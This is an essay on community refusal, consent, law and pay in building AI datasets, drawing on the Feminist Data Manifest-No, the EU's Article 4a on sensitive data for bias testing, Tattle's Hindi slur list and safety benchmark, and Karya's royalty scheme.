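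Feminist scholars applied these ideas to data. IRWG's *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2020) traces the declaration of that name to an August 2019 workshop organised by Patricia Garcia and Marika Cifor, who had also worked on Caswell's study of representational belonging. The *Manifest-No* contains 32 refusals, each paired with a commitment. For example:

- It rejects work "about minoritized people" and commits its supporters to working with and for them.
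- It rejects keeping data about people forever, and calls for data to be "laid to rest" when it no longer serves them.
- It rejects consent as a single click, and asks for consent that people can reverse.
- It rejects "damage centered" research, which collects evidence of suffering, in favour of research that helps people thrive.

A community can refuse in this sense and still collect data. Manifest-No's *why refusal* describes refusal as a "no" to inclusion on colonial terms and a "yes" to Indigenous peoples managing their own information. For example, a community archive could turn away a technology company while recording its own elders.

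The declaration also acknowledges that "Not everyone can safely refuse". For instance, someone who needs welfare payments may have to provide whatever information the application form requires.

Other feminists put more emphasis on the benefits of data. Pollicy's *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023), written for a data festival in Africa, also condemns the use of data to normalise bias and violence against women, but it describes gender data as useful for improving services. The festival's theme was that there can be no gender equality in AI without "data equality". A health ministry is unlikely to build a clinic if it does not know how many women lack one nearby. These writers argue from history and principle, so their declarations cannot show whether communities that refused ended up better off than those that took part.

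### When one member decides for the rest

The main objection to refusing to be in a dataset is that outsiders will describe the group anyway. Much of the apparent African American Language in the C4 dataset probably came from other people, and language models asked to speak as members of a group often sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. If people with Down syndrome left social media to avoid impostors, only the impostors would be left using Down syndrome hashtags. Advocates at the National Down Syndrome Society's annual conference wanted only people with Down syndrome to tell those stories.

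This objection is strongest when outsiders already publish a lot about the group. It is weaker for a private ceremony or an unwritten language, since outsiders may have nothing to use instead.

Members of a group also rarely all make the same choice. The Dalian researchers photographed 100 Uyghur students, out of about 12 million Uyghurs in China. If their method worked outside the laboratory, those 100 faces would have been enough to expose everyone else, including people who would have refused to take part. Preventing such a tool from being built could therefore require almost everyone in a community to refuse, which is unlikely in any large community.

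Refusing to take part can also affect other people. If three of a language's last five speakers decline to be recorded, younger members of their community may never hear the stories that only those three know. In a larger group, the people who refuse may be those with the most to fear, which leaves a dataset of comparatively safe people and a model that works best for them.

Refusing to join a dataset is also easier to reverse than joining one. A group that refuses this year can agree next year, provided the people who hold the knowledge are still alive, but nobody can recall every copy of a published dataset. A divided group therefore has good reason to begin with something less than full release.

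### Between refusal and release

| Approach | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Private benchmark | Developers get a score but cannot train on the test | Recordings sent to a company's servers for testing |
| Controlled access | Only approved people get the files | Approved users can leak or misuse them |
| No identity labels | Nobody can search the files for members of the group | Voices, faces and stories may still identify people |
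| Local model | Users' speech stays on their own device or a community server | Anyone who obtains the model can use it |

An LGBTQ+ organisation could keep 500 recordings as a private benchmark, run several speech recognition models on them and publish the error rates. This would put pressure on the developers with the highest error rates without letting any of them keep the recordings. The organisation would need to run the models on its own computers, or have a contract that stopped the company from keeping the recordings. Outsiders would also have to trust the published error rates, since they could not inspect the recordings.

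Databrary, a library of research videos of children, controls access by requiring researchers to complete ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics review board. This keeps out casual users, but would also exclude programmers in the community who have no university post. The value of institutional approval also depends on the institution. The Dalian study had an approval letter from the university where the students were photographed, but the letter was dated two months after the researchers had submitted their paper.

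Leaving out identity labels is easy, but then nobody can check whether a model treats the group fairly. A custodian could instead keep the labels in a separate file, compare the model's results across groups on request, and release only the averages. For very small groups, even an average can reveal an individual's result. If a dataset has only one non-binary speaker from Wales, the average for that group is that person's result.

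Local models mainly protect the people who use them. A Tibetan speech recogniser that runs on a phone does not have to send conversations to a company. But if its makers put the model online, the police can download it as easily as anyone else. Keeping recordings private would therefore achieve little for a group with a hostile government unless the group also restricted the models trained on those recordings.

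### What the law allows when testing for bias

Checking for discrimination often requires the information that people have most reason to withhold. An employer may know that its software rejects 30% of applicants, but it cannot tell whether the software rejects 60% of disabled applicants unless it knows who is disabled.

The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender. Explicit consent is one exception, and a law that serves a substantial public interest can create another. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly, but it is unclear whether this covers a label such as "non-binary".

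The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or welfare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a. This also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, such as an employer that buys recruitment software.

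The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse technically and protects people's privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
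- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and Parliament raised the standard to "strictly necessary". National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended strict necessity in January.

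Organisations can already use sensitive data under Article 4a, but the same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including bias checks, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Bias checks remain optional for all other systems.

The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, objected while the change was awaiting final adoption. EDF's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that organisations processing the data would not need people's consent, and would largely judge for themselves whether they needed the data and had kept within the limits. It warns of "turning inclusion into extraction", in which disabled people supply their faces, signing or voices while companies own the resulting products. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's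 data, but the final article does not exclude it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of sensitive data as one of the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

EDF's concern about oversight is reasonable, since an organisation's internal records help only if a regulator asks to see them. The ban on sharing rules out some of the worst outcomes, because a company cannot use Article 4a to publish or sell a dataset of disabled people's voices. But the company also cannot pass the data to a disability organisation that wants to check its results, and nobody can repeat the test once the company deletes the data. A community that wants a lasting benchmark will usually still need its contributors' explicit consent.

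American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about their race but generally may not ask applicants for other consumer loans, so anyone checking those loans for discrimination often has to guess race from surnames and addresses. British law lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality without asking for consent, but people can opt out in writing. Article 4a has no equivalent opt-out, although the GDPR's general right to object may help in some cases.

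## What do contributors get, and does taking part give them power?

Dataset contributors give their time and knowledge, and sometimes give up some privacy. In return they may get money, authorship of a paper or, as in World Wide Dishes, little more than the hope of better technology. Some also get a say in what happens to the data. Pay and influence do not always go together. A company can pay well for labels and ignore everything else the labellers tell it, while volunteers can run a whole project unpaid.

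Tattle, the Indian technology group whose contributors changed its labels, has tried to offer both. It builds datasets and tools to counter misinformation, hate and gender-based abuse online. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes two of its projects. Chandhiramowuli followed Tattle's work online from April to December 2024 and interviewed contributors and staff in 12 interviews, while helping the group draft principles on pay and governance. The study is therefore an account by someone who took part in Tattle's work, and Tattle commented on a draft.

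### A list of slurs and a Hindi safety test

Software that filters toxic language needs lists of slurs, and almost none exist for Indian languages. Tattle's list has more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Each entry records how severe the word is, whether people use it casually and what makes it offensive, with categories such as caste, religion and ableism. In April 2024, 8 to 10 contributors from four feminist media organisations added to the list in a shared spreadsheet during weekly one-hour video calls.

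The other project was a benchmark for MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and universities that was building safety tests for language models. The tests covered 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons funded Tattle to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for two of them as a pilot. The 23 contributors included social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. Tattle picked hate as the first hazard, and the group chose sex-related crimes together as the second. The contributors worked in small groups over six 90-minute online workshops. Tattle wanted to show that this process was better than translating English prompts by machine, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied only the process and did not compare the results.

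Contributors helped shape the categories as well as the entries. They pointed out that several Hindi slurs for women also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested "profession" as a new category. They also questioned the hazard "sex-related crimes" and argued for a focus on sexual violence. The two overlap only partly. Some sexual violence is not a crime in India, where the law has long exempted husbands from most rape charges, and soliciting is a crime there even when it involves no violence.

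### Handling abusive material

Contributors had to read slurs and imagine hateful requests, often about groups they belonged to or worked with. Tattle tried to limit their exposure by letting them open the documents only during the workshops, which took place no more than once a week. For the benchmark, Tattle also partnered with a mental health service that offered everyone counselling from therapists trained in trauma.

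Nobody had to write prompts alone. Some groups spent most of a session discussing reported hate crimes or the stereotypes they faced, and other contributors or Tattle's staff later turned the discussion into prompts. This helped people who found shared documents difficult, but a count of prompts per person would understate some people's contributions.

The precautions slowed the work. Each person spent nine hours in workshops, spread over six sessions, which a commercial firm could have fitted into a day or two. The study did not measure how much distress the precautions prevented, but contributors to earlier projects had asked for more discussion and collaboration.

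### What Tattle paid, and why funders may balk

Tattle paid contributors to the benchmark 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for data work. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so it divided the remaining money among those who did, paying them an extra 932 rupees per workshop. Someone who attended all six workshops would have earned about 16,400 rupees ($184).

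Most of the contributors Chandhiramowuli interviewed were satisfied with the pay and cared more about the project's aims. One, an assistant professor, said the money was "like a gift or a prize" and acknowledged that this was a privilege. But an author and policy consultant who had worked on an earlier Tattle project turned this one down because the pay was too low. Tattle paid everyone the same rate, although some had permanent jobs and others lived on short contracts.

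Ten times the industry rate sounds generous partly because the industry pays so little. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Fairwork, a research project on labour conditions, which found that only four of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage. A woman who had recently founded a data firm told Chandhiramowuli that newcomers quote very low prices to win contracts, so firms that pay workers properly lose them.

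Tattle concluded that funders were unlikely to pay for a larger dataset made this way. Even if all 23 contributors had attended every workshop, their pay would have come to about $2.10 per prompt, not counting staff and counselling. At that rate, contributors' pay for a million prompts would be about $2.1 million. A leading AI company could afford this, but would have little reason to pay it if another supplier offered something similar for a tenth of the price.

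### Most contributors did not want to govern the dataset

Slurs change, so somebody has to keep the slur list up to date. Social media companies might want the list, since they rarely employ people who understand online abuse in India. It was unclear whether they should have to pay for it and, if so, whether contributors should share the money and whether one contributor could refuse a particular buyer. Tattle did not want to settle all this alone, so it explored ways for contributors to govern its datasets collectively.

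Most contributors thought these decisions lay outside their expertise and belonged to Tattle. Some did not think of Tattle as an organisation, and spoke of "the project team" or the person who had invited them. When contributors did express a view, most wanted Instagram, X and YouTube to use the data, even for free. One called this unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", because the companies would never do the work themselves. By contrast, a researcher who had contributed before questioned the benchmark's licence and wanted more independence and control.

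Many contributors also had more urgent worries. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one asked why Tattle was trying to solve online abuse at all. Others saw online abuse as an extension of the domestic violence, attacks on lower castes and violence against queer people that they already dealt with in their work.

The finding comes from only a dozen interviews, some of them with staff, so it may not hold for other projects. It is still credible, because Chandhiramowuli and colleagues favour collective governance and had good reason to hope for a different answer. The finding also doesn't mean that contributors would accept any use of the data. A list of slurs could help someone write abuse that filters miss, and people who want Instagram to have the list may object to that use.

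Contributors can sensibly decline to govern, because governing is work too. If Tattle paid all 23 contributors its usual rate for four 90-minute meetings a year, it would spend 165,600 rupees, which is 44% of the most it could have paid them for making the benchmark. A panel of seven would cost 50,400 rupees a year, but someone would have to choose its members. If the meetings were unpaid, contributors with secure jobs would probably make most of the decisions.

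### Task, hour, royalty, authorship or ownership?

Tattle has paid by the task as well as by the hour. Karya, an Indian non-profit that offers phone-based data work to people on low incomes, promises royalties. Shared ownership is rarer. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes UbuntuAI, a proposal under which African artists would build a dataset of their work together, license it and divide the income. The proposal was still exploratory when the paper was written.

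| Reward | Example | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by task | An early Tattle project to label about 8,000 tweets | Work that people do alone, at their own pace | Discussion earns nothing, and rushing pays |
| Payment by hour | Tattle's benchmark workshops | Discussion, and slow or upsetting work | Contributors get nothing more if the data become valuable |
| Royalty | Karya | Data that several buyers want | Contributors get nothing extra unless someone buys the data again |
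| Authorship | Masakhane's translation research | Students and researchers | It pays no bills and makes names public |
| Shared ownership | UbuntuAI (a proposal) | Groups that want control over buyers and uses | Members have to run it |

Tattle paid the tweet labellers by the task because they could take as long as they liked. The benchmark depended on open-ended discussion, so paying per prompt would have penalised people who talked the most but wrote the fewest prompts. Contributors had no strong preference between the two payment methods.

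#### Karya's royalties

Karya's workers read sentences aloud, check recordings and do similar tasks on their phones. In 2023, Time reported that they earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus once someone had validated their recordings. Chandrika, a 30-year-old teacher, had $2.25 in her bank account before she started working for Karya. She earned $31.30 for about six hours of reading in Kannada, about as much as she had left from a month's teaching pay after bus fares.

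Manu Chopra, who runs Karya, explained the royalties in an interview with Samarthya-Howard (2025), *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya*. If a client pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If another client later buys the same dataset for $100, the workers get the full $100. According to Time, Karya divides this money among the workers based on the hours each person worked.

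On those figures, a single resale would raise the workers' total from $75 to $175, so the promise's value depends on how common resales are. An opinion article, Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, describes the royalty payments so far as "thin" but gives no amount.

Wages are better documented. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports 134,565 workers and $3.2 million in wages since it began, an average of about $24 each. Earnings vary widely. Some people sign up and do very little, while one woman in Assam has earned $1,500. In 2023, Karya capped each worker's earnings at that amount because it intended the work as a temporary supplement and wanted to pass it on to others. Grants paid the salaries of all 24 of its employees at the time, so buyers were not covering Karya's full costs.

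Royalties also conflict with open release. Karya helped collect speech from about 48,000 people for Project Vaani, a dataset of Indian dialects that its partners plan to publish openly. Once anyone can download the recordings for free, they have little resale value. Communities may still prefer open release, as most of Tattle's contributors did, but a project should not promise both open data and a lasting income from selling the data.

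Chopra says that the workers own the datasets "in principle". Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* quotes a colleague explaining that Karya's own licence entitles workers to another payment whenever someone buys the data again. As Karya describes the arrangement, workers have a worthwhile claim on the income but no vote on who may buy the data.

Good pay also attracts people who are already well connected. When Karya announced 100 places in a village WhatsApp group, every applicant was a man and most had the same surname. It now gives access codes to local charities, which pass them on to poorer people, and aims for at least 60% women.

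#### Credit as payment

Masakhane, the African language research network, credits contributors as researchers. *Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 400 participants in Masakhane's online community. The network's 2020 translation paper has fewer than 50 authors, so most members were not authors. World Wide Dishes made some of its ambassadors co-authors of a paper, but not the many people who had only described dishes.

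Being a co-author of a paper can help a student win a doctoral place, but it is of little use to a farmer who has recorded proverbs. Journals and conferences normally expect every author to approve a paper before submission, so a co-author can refuse. Paid annotators almost never have a comparable right over a dataset. However, the co-author's refusal covers only the paper, and the organisers could still publish the data.

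### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, divide participation into three kinds:

- *Work*: people produce or correct data, often without knowing it, as when a website asks them to pick out traffic lights to prove they are human.
- *Consultation*: organisers ask for opinions in a workshop or a short project and then decide for themselves.
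- *Justice*: organisers and communities build a long partnership that benefits both.

In these terms, participation-washing means passing off work or consultation as justice. The American planner Sherry Arnstein, whom Birhane and colleagues quote, raised a similar worry in 1969. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a subtler version, in which an organisation adopts the suggestions it likes but keeps control of the agenda and of what it owns.

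Meta's Trusted Partner programme may be an example of taking part without gaining power. Meta presented it as a collaboration with expert organisations that represent marginalised users. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite a review in which some of those partners said the scheme was under-resourced and left them with the work and risk of reporting abuse, with no commitment from Meta to act.

Sloane and colleagues recommend that organisations treat participation as work by asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying them. Tattle and Karya both pay well by local standards. Tattle also went beyond consultation, because contributors changed the categories and scope of its datasets. But it fell short of what Sloane and colleagues call justice, since contributors had no formal control over who would use the results, and different people worked with it for a few weeks at a time.

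The contributors had real influence, and Tattle is open about what it has not solved, so it would be unfair to call this participation-washing. The risk is that an AI company could later run the Hindi benchmark and advertise that Indian women had helped make its model safe, although the women had never discussed the model with the company. It helps to be honest about the limits of participation. In a foreword for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Hetan Shah wrote that people are especially frustrated when they are told they can shape something and then discover how little is open to change.

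### Influence inside a project and control over its results

Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful about participation. They argue that it can bring in knowledge that engineers lack and give participants new skills, contacts and confidence. Many of these benefits are gradual and hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis can make good participation look wasteful.

Birhane and colleagues describe the limits of participation. A private workshop cannot replace a law, because its participants have no authority over anyone else. Tattle's contributors could describe abuse precisely, but only a government can compel Instagram to remove it. Birhane and colleagues also distinguish inclusion from participation, since an organisation can include someone in a group without letting them decide anything. Participation also takes effort, because people have to learn a good deal about a technology before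 they can argue with its developers.

Masakhane shows why influence inside a project may not be enough. Its members voted on meeting agendas, chose their own roles and could object at any stage, but this gave them no control over outsiders. They published their work openly, so a large company could still profit from it more than the speakers did. The same would be true of Tattle if it published the slur list for free, even if it held many meetings first.

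### How much do participants usually decide?

Tattle's contributors had more influence than most. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI systems.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
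| Have a say in the model, such as its features or aims | 8 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Sixty-eight projects used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-playing to find out people's preferences, and 57 of those consulted people only once.

Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, so they would probably have missed any community that rejected AI at the first meeting. The zero is therefore weaker evidence than the low number of repeat meetings. The review also includes interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners, who said they had wanted to give people more influence but faced short grants, pressure to publish and managers' targets.

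A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), has more favourable results. It catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and classed 39 as community-led. Participants helped define the problem in 85. These results do not show that practice has improved since 2023, because the survey excluded projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions. Its searches were also mostly in English and German, and half the projects were in North America or Europe. Even among the projects it included, participants were involved in model training in only 16 and model development in 9, and only three were cases of co-governance.

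By these standards, Tattle did well on scope and repeated contact. But it chose its own contributors, like most of the project leaders in the earlier review, and MLCommons had already decided that the result would be a safety benchmark.

### Why local participation fits poorly with general-purpose models

Much of the theory of participation comes from workplaces and neighbourhoods, where it is fairly clear who will use a system and for what. But a clinic, a bank and a school may all use the same general-purpose language model. Suresh and colleagues argue that this range of uses creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far the people affected can shape such a model directly.

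Contributors have little power partly because companies own the models. Companies answer to their shareholders and are seldom liable for what customers do with their products, so they have little reason to share decisions. When Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for its chatbot, the company kept those with broad agreement and dropped the contested ones. The participants had no say over the model's other training data, its uses or its release.

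The other cause, which would remain even if a charity owned the model, is that people know most about their own circumstances but have to talk in generalities when a model is meant for everyone. A teacher can judge a tutoring program for her own class much better than she can decide whether respect should matter more than clarity in a general-purpose model. Sloane and colleagues add a financial argument. Technology companies expect to bring a product to new places at little extra cost, but they would have to find and pay new participants in each one.

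Tattle's benchmark avoids part of this problem. Its contributors discussed particular insults and crimes in a language they used every day, yet anyone can run their prompts on any model that handles Hindi. Two thousand prompts are enough for a useful test, although they would be a negligible share of a training corpus. Contributors can therefore have more effect on how developers test a general-purpose model than on how they train it, a pattern also seen in Mushkani's catalogue. But the developer still decides whether a bad score is a reason to delay a release.

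### Organisations that outlast a workshop

Suresh and colleagues propose a layer of organisations between general-purpose models and the products built on them. Each would be a non-profit, union, local government or advocacy group that looks after the datasets, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare. For example, patients' groups could pool recordings of different dialects and list known dangers, such as software that repeats doctors' biases about pain. A hospital that wanted a program to write up consultations could start from this work, and its own patients could still decide against the program.

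These examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed them with experts in each field. The proposal does suit what happened at Tattle, because an organisation with staff can watch over a project's licence for years, unlike somebody who joins for nine hours. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a complementary tool, a "participation ledger" meant to make contributions traceable so that contributors can be paid and their terms enforced.

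The three disability organisations that wrote their own licences provide some evidence for standing bodies. Unlike most of Tattle's contributors, their project leads had firm views on who should use their data. Choksi and colleagues explain that each lead was already responsible for the dataset, and that two of the three belonged to the communities they represented. People may be readier to govern data when it is part of their job. But the comparison is loose, because the organisations had signed up for research that included these decisions.

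Standing bodies have internal disputes. When the organisation for people with dwarfism publicly supported Black Lives Matter, some members posted hostile comments or filed formal complaints, and the leadership put people on probation. A body that speaks for a community on AI would face similar disputes and need a way to settle them.

### Has anyone stopped or changed a release?

The clearest case is Te Hiku Media, which kept its Māori recordings from outside companies, arguing that Māori people should build and benefit from any tools made with the recordings. Birhane and colleagues count this refusal as a form of participation. It worked because Te Hiku held the files and had the skills to build speech recognition itself, so it could refuse and still have the technology.

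Other groups, including the makers of the Dholuo speech dataset and the three disability organisations, have set the terms of a release without preventing it. In all these cases, the group or its representatives already had authority over the data. Projects in which ordinary contributors overruled the organisers are much harder to find. At Tattle, the researcher who objected to the licence could only use persuasion to try to change it.

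People can also gain power without an invitation to participate. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI in writing. They had bargaining power because they had a union and the studios needed their work. Tattle's contributors have a weaker form of this power, because a list of slurs goes out of date and a platform that relied on it would need new entries every year. Contributors could withhold those entries until the platform agreed to terms, but most of those interviewed would rather the platform had the list.
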